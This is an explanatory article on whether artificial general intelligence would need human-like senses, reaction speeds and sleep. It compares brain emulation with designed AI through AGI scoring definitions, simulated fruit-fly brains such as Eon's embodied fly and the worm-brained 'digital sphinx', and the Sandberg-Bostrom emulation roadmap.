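# Would artificial general intelligence need human-like senses and mental rhythms? Brain emulation and designed AI compared

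## Senses, rhythms and two ways to build a general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across most kinds of cognitive work. It is modeled on the human mind, which comes with a body. People sense the world through their eyes, ears, skin, nose and tongue. They react within a fraction of a second, notice only a small part of what reaches their senses, and sleep for about a third of their lives. Researchers disagree over how much of this a machine would need to share. The answer depends partly on what "need" means and partly on how the machine is built.

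Most AI today is designed (or de novo) AI, which engineers build and train without copying any particular brain. The other route is whole brain emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the basic plan, which is to scan one particular brain in fine detail and model it in software so faithfully that the model behaves essentially as the original would. On their hypothesis, the builders would need a full inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but they would not have to understand how the brain produces thought.

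Sandberg and Bostrom define "emulation" strictly. They describe a system with a state x and inputs I, where a rule f determines the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also the same, apart from a relabelling of the states. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, they relax this standard and accept a copy that stays within the range of what the original brain might have done. Senses matter a great deal under this definition because each new state depends on the inputs. A copied brain that receives nothing along its optic nerve will pass through different states from the original, however good the scan was.

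Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to specify its writer's brain. General-purpose language models are even further from being copies. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping.

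A third route mixes the two: engineers borrow features of a brain's design for an AI system that copies no individual. They often work from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people pursue emulation itself in the hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. The terms for these approaches are sometimes used loosely. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, although the name suggests an emulation. Functional MRI, one of the project's main methods, cannot distinguish single neurons, so the model could at best predict coarse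 patterns of brain activity.

### Channels, rates and rhythms

A sensory modality is a channel of input, such as vision or touch, with its own kind of signal and its own processing. People have no separate modality for text, so they read by sight or, in braille, by touch. A language model receives text directly as tokens, which are often pieces of words. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, therefore counts text as a separate modality for machines. It describes this modality as an easier version of reading, because the machine never has to find the letters in a picture, but notes that converting text into tokens loses information and leaves models prone to trouble with spelling.

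No mind can give full weight to every input, so people and animals favour some over others, a process called selective attention. Burnell and colleagues describe it as goal-directed and distinguish it from a second, bottom-up kind, as when a sudden noise makes someone turn round. A driver needs a good balance of the two to keep watching the road but still notice a child at the kerb. The "attention" in a language model is a mathematical operation for weighting earlier tokens, and the shared name does not show whether it resembles attention in people or animals.

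A system's update rate is the number of times a second that it takes in new input or revises its output. A cognitive rhythm is a recurring pattern in mental activity, ranging from brain waves that last fractions of a second to the daily cycle of sleep. The figures below are typical textbook values for healthy adults, and all vary with the person and the task.

| Human timing | Typical figure |
|---|---|
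| Simple reaction time (pressing a button when a light comes on) | 0.2 to 0.25 seconds |
| Rapid eye movements while looking at a scene | about 3 per second |
| Gap between one speaker and the next in conversation | about 0.2 seconds |
| One sleep cycle, from light sleep through deep sleep to dreaming | about 90 minutes |

Several of these numbers depend on the body as much as on thought. Reaction time includes the delay while signals travel along nerves and muscles contract. The eyes dart about because only a small patch at the centre of the retina sees fine detail, and a camera that is equally sharp across its whole image would not need to move for this reason. In conversation, however, people need around 0.6 seconds to find and begin a single word, so a listener who replies after 0.2 seconds must have started preparing before the other person finished. To talk with people at their pace,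 a machine would have to predict as they do or compute much faster than they do.

### Three meanings of "need"

The claim that AGI would need senses, sleep or a human pace could mean any of three things. The feature might be necessary for competence, meaning that the machine could not do some of the work people do without it. It might be necessary for fidelity, meaning that a copy of a particular mind would stop behaving like the original without it. Or it might be necessary for experience, meaning that without it there would be nothing it is like to be the system, and so perhaps the system would have no interests that others ought to respect.

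Some people have no sense of smell, a few of them from birth, and they become accountants, surgeons and physicists like anyone else. This suggests that a machine could be competent at nearly all cognitive work without smell. Burnell and colleagues suggest that smell could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing, but they leave open how important it is for intelligence in general.

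The answer is different if the goal is to copy a particular person faithfully. An emulated chef that received no smells would season food differently and enjoy it less, as the original chef would after a nose injury. Without smell, even an emulated accountant would miss a gas leak that the original would have noticed. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap includes smell and taste in its section on simulating an environment.

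The experience of people without smell suggests that a mind can be fully conscious without that sense. A chemical sensor that labels a vapour "coffee" gives a machine information, but nobody has shown that it also gives the machine the experience of smelling coffee. It is equally unclear whether a brain emulation would have that experience if it were fed a simulated smell.

Sandberg and Bostrom define a "mind emulation" as a brain model good enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind, and a "person emulation" as a mind emulation of a particular person. On these definitions, any true copy of a person has experience, which makes fidelity and experience easy to confuse. But an engineer can check only behaviour and internal activity, and a sceptic could accept that a copy passes every such check while doubting that it feels anything. Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop set the philosophy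 of mind aside, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report, so the engineering literature on emulation covers fidelity at length but contains very little on experience.

### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

Competence seems the easiest of the three to settle because it can be tested, though much depends on which abilities the test includes. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, apparently with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

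*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus helped to write, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten broad abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and visual processing, auditory processing and speed are among the ten. Touch and motor skill are not scored, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also state that an AGI need not have a body. One test involves moving a mouse pointer quickly, but the mouse can be virtual.

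The table uses the sub-test weights from Hendrycks and colleagues to calculate how well a system could do if text were its only input and output, which they do not work out themselves. The table assumes that the system is perfect at everything it can attempt.

| Ability (10% each) | Text-only maximum | What the system cannot attempt |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9% | Recognising famous faces and songs |
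| Reading and writing | 10% | – |
| Mathematics | 10% | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 8% | Pattern puzzles in picture form |
| Working memory | 2% | Holding sounds, images or mixtures in mind |
| Long-term memory storage | 6% | Faces, voices, films and drawn designs |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 8% | Naming pictures quickly, sketching |
| Visual processing | 0% | All of it |
| Auditory processing | 0% | All of it |
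| Speed | 9% | Moving a pointer |
| **Total** | **62%** | |

Vision and hearing account directly for 20 of the 38 lost points. Working memory accounts for another eight, and the other ten come from tests scattered through the remaining abilities. A stricter examiner would lower the score to 57% by also withholding points for four of the speed tests still counted and one memory test, because their examples include pictures or sounds. This definition of AGI requires 100%, so no improvement in reasoning could make a text-only system qualify.

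That result follows from the choice of abilities and is open to question. An educated adult who has been blind from birth would also lose most of the points for vision, yet nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. So the score measures how closely a system matches a typical sighted and hearing adult, which is narrower than general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable and advise readers to look at the whole profile before the total.

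Other critics think the total is too forgiving. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an arithmetic average lets strength in one ability make up for the near-absence of another. A text-only system is a clear example. If its ten scores were instead combined by taking the tenth root of their product, its two zeros would make the result zero. The tests also may not carry over to machines at all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that decades of use on people show that a test is reproducible, but not that it measures the same property in a machine. For example, a fast reply to a simple prompt may reflect alertness in a person and a good network connection in a chatbot.

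Burnell and colleagues take that last worry seriously. They too list ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory and reasoning, but speed is not one of them. They consider processing speed at least partly cognitive, because it depends on how well a system chooses its strategies, but they note that it also depends on hardware and networks. They would measure it separately, across every kind of task, because a self-driving car that spots a hazard too late is not useful. They would compare a system with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school, faculty by faculty, rather than adding up points.

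The two approaches would judge a slow copy of a person differently. Suppose someone emulated a brilliant, well-educated adult and ran the emulation at a hundredth of normal speed. Under the first definition, it would lose all ten points for speed, six more for fluency tests with a time limit of about a minute, and one for conversation without long delays. It could score no more than 83%, so it would fall short of AGI even though it reasoned as a generally intelligent person does. The DeepMind framework would measure its speed separately and still count its reasoning as human reasoning. Neither approach requires a specifically human pace. Hendrycks and colleagues give full marks to any system that meets or beats the average educated adult, so their speed tests set a minimum but no maximum.

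Burnell and colleagues are less settled on senses. They write in a footnote that a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently, though each extra one would probably help. Yet they also hold that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They divide perception into sight, hearing and text, plus the ability to combine the senses, so a text-only system would lag badly in perception. The rule about lagging therefore seems to leave little room for the AGI without eyes or ears that the footnote allows. The framework does not require brain waves or sleep, because it concerns what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. A machine that never slept could pass if it learned and remembered as well as people do.

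### Where the two routes stand in late 2026

Designed AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. On that index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, and newer models have since scored higher. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, now more than a year old, 57% on their own scale.

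Nobody has emulated the brain of any mammal. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the largest complete map of a nervous system is of a male fruit fly, with just over 166,000 neurons. Mapping projects for the mouse cover only part of the brain, and no one can yet map the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. The start-up Eon Systems has connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, but its own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as a work in progress. The company hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

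Researchers have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, which can make a copy of a brain seem closer than it is. Schons describes the most ambitious of these simulations, run at Fudan University in China in 2024. It used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The team had no wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's head, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show a single cell. They gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses a real one has.

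## A simulated fruit fly and a worm brain in a fly's body

A simulated fruit fly is the nearest thing to an emulated brain with its own body. Neuroscientists have mapped the fly's entire nervous system, and decades of experiments have shown what many of its neurons do. Researchers can therefore study whether each sense reaches the simulated brain through the right neurons, and what difference it makes if it does not, which nobody can yet do for a person.

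### A brain made of very simple neurons

Most simulations of the fly's brain use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which reduces a nerve cell to a single voltage. Signals from other cells push the voltage up or down, and between signals it leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, called a spike, and the voltage returns to its resting level. The model leaves out the shape of the cell and most of its chemistry.

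Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the brain of an adult fly out of these neurons. Two equations govern each one:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting level of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input from other neurons. The constant T, which is 20 milliseconds (ms), sets how slowly the voltage responds, and τ, which is 5 ms, sets how quickly the input fades. g jumps 1.8 ms after an upstream neuron spikes. The jump is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses that join the two neurons on the map, and it is negative if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. The neuron fires at −45 mV and then cannot respond for 2.2 ms.

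In the model, one spike through one synapse raises a neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 mV, and the gap between rest and threshold is 7 mV. About 160 excitatory synapses would have to transmit a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire, and it would fire about 9 ms later. Most neurons instead reach threshold by adding up repeated spikes from many partners.

The published model has 127,400 of these neurons. People often give the number as about 140,000, which comes from a later version of the same map. The FlyWire consortium, which made the map, puts that version's final count at 139,255. Shiu and colleagues took every number in the equations from earlier work except the 0.275 mV, which they tuned themselves.

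This brain had no body, so the team simulated the taste of sugar by making its sugar-sensing neurons spike at random moments, at an average rate of 10 to 200 times a second. They then watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Sugar made MN9 fire, and adding a bitter taste reduced its firing, as happens in living flies. When the team instead stimulated 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, activity spread to the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

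The team could compare 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91% agreed. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the cell types in the largest experiment have nothing to do with feeding, so "no response" was usually the right answer. Without that experiment, the agreement was 84%. A more impressive result involved a class of taste neurons that earlier work had linked to an attraction to mild salt. In the simulation, however, these neurons suppressed feeding. When the team switched them on with light in living flies, the flies became less willing to feed on weak sugar.

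To test whether this success depends on the wiring or would occur in any network of the same size, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random and repeated the sugar test. MN9 fired in every run with the true map, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled maps. The comparison is biased towards the true map, because the team had tuned their free parameter on this same response. Still, the model's accuracy stayed at 85% or better when they raised or lowered that parameter by 30%, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

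A map of connections does not include everything a simulation needs. About a quarter of the fly's neurons release glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit the next cell, and the team assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding. The simulated neurons are also silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting an unstimulated neuron does nothing. This may be why the model missed a feeding neuron that probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Simulating one second of fly time took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

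### Eon's fly in its loop

Philip Shiu went on to work at Eon Systems, the start-up that in March 2026 connected this brain model to a simulated body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), released a month earlier, also describes using the whole-brain map as a controller for a fly's body. Eon's fly got more attention, partly because the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In Eon's video, the fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean off some dust, walks on and eats.

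Eon connected the parts in a closed loop, so the fly's actions change what it senses next. An event in the virtual world activates the sensory neurons that carry that kind of signal in a real fly. The brain model then runs, and software reads the activity of a few output neurons. Most of these are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Controllers turn the readings into leg movements, and the fly's new position determines its next sensations. The simulated body has 87 joints and is based on an X-ray scan of a real fly.

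| Event in the virtual world | Neurons that Eon activates | Neurons that Eon reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leg or the proboscis touches sugar | Taste neurons | MN9 | Feeding |
| "Virtual dust" gathers on the fly | Touch neurons of the antennae | Antennal descending neurons | Grooming with the forelegs |
| The fly meets taste cues on the way to food | Taste neurons | DNa01 and DNa02 for turning, oDN1 for speed | Walking towards the food |
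| Images reach the eyes | Neurons across the visual system | None with much effect | Hardly any |

The last row is easy to miss in the video. Eon used a separate connectome-based model of fly vision to work out how the visual neurons should respond, then copied that activity into the brain model. The company says this activity is still somewhat "decorative". The fly appears to see the banana but finds it by taste.

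The brain and the body exchange data every 15 ms, or about 67 times a second. Eon Systems acknowledges that this may be too slow for some behaviours but doesn't name any. It should be fast enough for walking, because a fruit fly at a brisk pace takes around ten steps a second with each leg, which leaves six or seven exchanges per step. Flight would be much harder to control. The wings beat about 200 times a second, so three wingbeats would pass between exchanges, and a fly that starts to roll in mid-air begins to correct itself within about 5 ms. The escape jump is even faster. A command in the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers the jump, reaches the jump muscle in about a millisecond, but if a touch came just after an exchange, the brain model would not receive it for almost 15 ms. The demonstration did not encounter this limit because Eon's fly neither flew nor jumped.

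Eon also had to choose how fast a drop of sugar makes the taste neurons fire, and how sharply a given burst in DNa02 turns the body. It set these values by hand and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. The simulation also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A real fly loses interest in sugar as it fills up, but very little in Eon's fly could change in that way.

The walking in the video comes from controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies, so its lifelike gait is almost no evidence about the brain model. Feeding and grooming come from the brain model, but Shiu and colleagues had already produced the matching neural activity without a body. Eon added the loop between brain and body, in which the simulated brain controls when the fly walks, grooms and eats, and the fly's movements change the sensations the brain receives. That is a real step,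 though well short of an upload. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said it was fair to say the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

### A worm brain that walks on six legs

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington published a deliberately absurd reply, *The digital sphinx*, in which a worm's brain controls a fly's body.

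The worm was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long nematode with 302 neurons and no legs. Brunton and colleagues simulated its connectome, which has 82 sensory neurons, 140 motor neurons and 80 neurons in between. The fly's body had 148 sensors that reported the angles of its legs and trunk and how fast those angles were changing. The team mixed these readings at random and sent the mixtures to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They ignored what each neuron does in a worm, so a neuron that normally detects a chemical could receive the angle of a fly's knee.

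At the other end they placed a second, artificial network, the decoder. It compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and converted those into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The team trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to reproduce the recorded leg movements of real flies. They left the random mixing and the worm's connections unchanged.

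The simulated fly body with a worm's brain walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and correct leg coordination. Brunton and colleagues call this result scientifically meaningless. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total.

The sphinx could walk because scrambling a signal does not destroy the information in it. The knee angle arrived at the wrong neuron, but it still rose and fell with every step, and the decoder could learn whatever code came out of the worm's network. Similarly, with enough practice, someone can type fluently on a keyboard with its keys in random places, and a reader of the finished page could not tell where the keys had been. The sphinx's walking therefore shows that usable information about the body could get through, but not that it travelled along the right neurons.

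That may be all a machine needs to be competent. A designed robot can send its joint angles to any part of its network, as long as the network learns to use them in training. But an emulation of a particular animal, in Sandberg and Bostrom's strict sense, has to match the animal's internal states as well as its behaviour. A signal that reached the wrong neurons would put the emulation into states the original would never have entered, even if a trained decoder kept the legs moving properly. Brunton and colleagues likewise refuse to call the sphinx an emulation, because its components have lost their biological meaning.

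The sphinx's 148 sensors supplied data throughout, and the team did not publish a run with them disconnected, so the sphinx does not prove that a walking animal can do without senses. It is also not a replica of Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon, too, joined its pieces with deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand between known neurons and known behaviours. If Eon's account is right, its fly had no decoder that could learn to make up for misdirected senses. But people could still have adjusted the links until the behaviour looked right, which would leave someone watching the video with much the same problem.

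eLife published three reviews alongside *The digital sphinx*. All three reviewers welcomed the paper's warning but criticised its experiment. Brunton and colleagues assert that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, but they did not test one. The first reviewer asked them to do so, along with a shuffled worm connectome and some simpler systems. The reviewer also pointed out that imitating a short stretch of behaviour might simply be an easy task, and that the criticism of Eon applies equally to academic models that fill in missing values by reinforcement learning.

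The other two reviewers suspected that walking was a convenient choice of task. Worms crawl and flies walk with rhythmic movements, so the decoder may have picked up a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and passed it on to the legs. In that case the model would be a poor copy of a fly but not meaningless. A worm's connectome might do far worse at a task such as navigating by sight. The third reviewer also asked how anyone could have recognised the model as a bad one without knowing it from the start. If the middle of the model had been a fly's brain with the correct sensory connections, would anything in the results have shown whether it was meaningful?

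These objections limit how far the result generalises, but it still shows that a convincing walk does not prove the wiring is correct, since a brain with scrambled senses produced one. One way researchers can partly answer the third reviewer's question is to break the wiring on purpose and see whether the behaviour survives, as Shiu and colleagues did with their shuffled maps. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network might make Eon's fly walk, and that Eon had not published enough detail to rule this out.

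The other test is to predict something new and look for it in living animals. Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a model, built from the fly's connectome, that identified ten types of neuron as likely to coordinate grooming. When researchers activated one inhibitory type in real flies, the flies stopped grooming almost immediately, which supports the model in a way that a video of a simulated fly cleaning itself could not.

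The Washington group also used a connectome to search for the source of the fly's stepping rhythm, in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2026). A central pattern generator is a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. The team simulated the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, and activated its descending inputs to see which ones made the legs move. The strongest was DNg100, which biologists already knew as a command neuron for walking. The team then pruned the network to a core of three neurons, one inhibitory and two excitatory, that could produce the rhythm. In the simulation, the walking rhythm can start inside the nerve cord with no timing signal from the senses, though the senses are still needed to fit each step to the ground.

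### Maps that reach the body

The map behind Eon's fly stops at the neck, but in 2026 researchers published several that include the nerve cord. In *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, published in July, Cheong, Eichler and Stürner (2026) analysed the nerve cord of a male fly and found that the pathways from descending neurons to motor neurons fall into modules. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents MaleCNS, a map of the central brain, optic lobes and nerve cord of a single male. A third map, of one female's brain and nerve cord, took 155 proofreaders about three and a half years to correct.

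The female map bears most directly on what a simulated brain needs from a body. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, traced connections among roughly 160,000 neurons, including those that link the nervous system to the muscles, glands and gut. They then estimated how strongly each neuron could influence every other by calculating how a steady signal fed into one neuron would spread. In the calculation, each downstream neuron adds up its inputs, weighting each by its share of that neuron's synapses, until the activity settles. Repeating this across the whole map gave about 24 billion scores.

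In most cases, the neurons that drive a body part are influenced most strongly by sensors in the same part. The throat muscles, for instance, respond mainly to sensors in the throat, and their movement stimulates those sensors again. Weaker long-distance connections link these local loops to produce behaviours such as feeding and escape. The brain areas for learning and navigation have little direct influence on the muscles, and Bates and colleagues describe their role as supervision. Rachel Wilson, one of the team, says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that the local loops probably drive most actions.

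Landing is a good example. As the ground approaches, a descending neuron called DNp10 appears to make the fly stretch out its legs. Sensors in the legs feed another neuron that could inhibit DNp10, so the stretching can stop as soon as a foot touches down. A brain model without legs would lack the signal that ends the movement.

The loops also mix the senses. One neuron takes signals from position sensors in the legs and connects to a cell that can dampen parts of the visual system. Bates and colleagues suggest that this connection keeps a walking fly from reacting to the ground sweeping past. If so, a simulated fly with perfect eyes but no position sensors in its legs would see differently from a real one. Simulators therefore cannot add senses one at a time and expect each to work as it does in the animal.

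Eon compares its method to predicting a car's motion from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. That works well for a car because it has few controls and the engine does none of the steering. A fly's brain probably sends more than a few simple commands, because the female fly has 1,316 descending neurons to carry them but only 1,031 neurons that act directly on muscles, glands or internal organs. Eon reads only a handful of the descending neurons and leaves the rest of the work to trained controllers. These controllers therefore replace the nerve cord, which seems to do much of the fly's own control and which Eon names as a useful next addition.

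Short loops can also be quick. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, compared them to reflex circuits that would speed up behaviour slightly. A simulation could give such loops their own fast update rate and let the brain exchange data more slowly, instead of using the same 15 ms exchange for a throat reflex and a decision about where to walk.

All of this is based more on anatomy than on recordings of activity. The influence scores do not distinguish exciting a neuron from inhibiting it, and Bates and colleagues warn that the scores cannot replace experiments. So far the team has identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of the synapses in the map. Bhattacharya also wants to see experiments on the loops, because researchers have found mismatches between wiring and activity in flies and worms.

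### Flies that play video games

Janelia, Google and their partners released the finished version of MaleCNS on 3 September 2026. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student in computer science at Georgia Tech, showed a Minecraft fly that ran on the new map, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). Events in the game stimulated the simulated neurons, and their activity influenced whether the fly flew, groomed itself or looked for food. Others soon used the map to play Doom and Super Mario 64, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported, and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Within two weeks, people had made virtual flies that parked cars, carved kebabs and posted on LinkedIn.

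The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that most of those with available code did not contain a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly had said that it was overtrained on one song and failed on others, so it could not have been using its eyes much. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself by the standard training method for artificial networks. Mineault argues that the connectome is irrelevant in those cases. The sphinx illustrated the same problem, though with a worm's connectome instead of a fly's.

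Mineault explains that a connectome records the number of synapses between two neurons but not the strength or delay of each synapse, or the electrical properties of the cells. A programmer has to supply these missing details to get from the map to behaviour. Some viewers worried that people were tormenting the virtual flies, and one raised the possibility of torture. Mineault answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

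*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a hobby project that paid more attention to sensory input than the others did. It simulates the entire male map with the same neuron model and parameters that Shiu and colleagues used. A webcam serves as the simulated fly's eyes, and its motor neurons drive a small walking machine. The machine's motion sensors send signals back to the fly's senses of balance and leg position. Brain and body exchange data every 20 ms. On a consumer graphics card, the simulation runs about one and a half times faster than a real fly. Two years earlier, Shiu and colleagues reported a 300-fold slowdown for a smaller brain on an ordinary processor.

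Vision was harder to get working than speed. When the builder fed camera images to the simulated eye, the signal faded out after the first few layers of cells. In a real fly, these early visual neurons communicate through smooth changes in voltage rather than spikes. The integrate-and-fire model can pass on only spikes, so the cells further in stayed almost silent whatever the images showed. The builder got round this by calculating the motion in the image with ordinary computer-vision software and feeding the result directly into the simulated fly's motion detectors. The wiring from there on responded sensibly. Movement in one direction made the left steering neuron fire at 26 spikes a second and the right one at 2, and an approaching object triggered the giant fibre.

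A second fault affected the brain's background activity. Any sufficiently strong stimulus switched on about 410 cells in the circuits for smell and memory, which then fired 400 times a second indefinitely. Unlike real neurons, the simulated ones never tire. After the first such stimulus, the model could not return to its resting state, so it processed all later sensory input with these cells still firing.

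The rig therefore has a working loop, with connections to named neurons and signals flowing both ways, but its body is a crude match for a fly's. The builder reduces the activity of the leg motor neurons to two numbers, the speeds of the left and right motors. The balance signals go to the halteres, small organs that a fly uses to steady itself in the air, although the machine only walks. Much of what the brain receives is unlike anything a fly would feel.

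### A body wired muscle by muscle

At the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience in Washington in November 2026, researchers from Janelia presented a more careful attempt. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, that the team reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images and connected it to the nerve-cord map. They linked each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and each of thousands of bristles and other receptors to the sensory neurons that carry its signals.

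That is nearly the reverse of the sphinx, in which any sensor could feed any neuron. The Janelia group checked the model's neural activity as well as its movements. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk to the left or right, a group of descending neurons that adjust the gait produced patterns of activity like those in living flies as they turn. The team then activated the same neurons while the virtual fly was walking straight ahead, and it turned.

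Agreement in both directions is much better evidence than a lifelike walk, since there is no particular reason to expect a scrambled network to use the same steering neurons as a real fly. It is not yet conclusive, because the model relies on machine learning, and training can hide errors in the wiring, as the sphinx was designed to demonstrate. Shuffling the links between bristles and neurons would show how much the correct links contribute. Outside groups will be able to try this once the Janelia team releases the model, which it had not done by late November.

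## What a human brain emulation would have to be given

Researchers can wire up a virtual fly bristle by bristle and check it against living flies. They cannot yet do this for people, so human brain emulation is still only planned. Most later work starts from the roadmap Sandberg and Bostrom wrote after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They ask how finely a computer would have to model a human brain, and what body, surroundings and chemistry the emulation would need.

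### How finely to copy a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from a few hundred high-level modules down to quantum states. Lower levels need less theory, because scientists understand basic physics better than they understand brain areas, but they need far more computing power. The table gives the 2008 estimates for five of the levels, assuming a human brain running at normal speed.

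| What the model tracks | Updates per second | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Single neurons and their spikes | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 10,000 |
| The same, plus concentrations of chemicals | 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| Every molecule | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

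The fly models built from integrate-and-fire neurons belong in the second row. The 10¹⁸ in that row looks like an error, since the roadmap's inputs (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10¹⁹. In an informal poll at the workshop, most experts thought a human emulation would need a level of detail between single spiking neurons and chemical concentrations. Two hoped that a coarser model would be enough. Two others suspected that the first emulations would have to track the states or positions of protein complexes.

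All of this assumes scale separation, which means that someone can predict the larger or slower scale of a system without following the smaller or faster one. A programmer can work out what a chip will do from its ones and zeros without tracking the electric currents, but turbulent water lacks this separation because small eddies keep changing large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain resembles the chip at some level, perhaps at the synapse, where a simple rule might replace the detailed chemistry. They accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. They cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced a sensory decision, so small disturbances can grow. But that result mainly counts against averaging over groups of neurons, because a spiking model still includes every cell.

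They reason the same way about rhythms. Some neuroscientists think that neurons firing in step help to bind features such as colour and shape into one perceived object. Sandberg and Bostrom take no position on this. They argue that if such oscillations matter and arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct and complete simulation of those properties will produce them, without anyone having to program a 40-hertz rhythm or understand what it does.

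A time step that is too long can make a simulation incorrect. At 100 updates a second, each cycle of a 40-hertz rhythm would get only two and a half updates, too few to give it any shape, while at 1,000 it would get 25. Long steps can also create false rhythms. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that long steps can make simulated neurons fire together when real ones would not, and that this false synchrony fades as the steps get shorter. Researchers who see a promising rhythm in an emulation should therefore check that it persists with a shorter step.

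What an emulation would have to be given also depends on its level of detail. The body's daily clock relies on genes that switch one another on and off inside cells over about 24 hours. The roadmap includes gene activity only at a level more detailed than the chemical concentrations in the table's fourth row. An emulation at any of the levels most of the workshop favoured would therefore have no daily clock unless someone added one.

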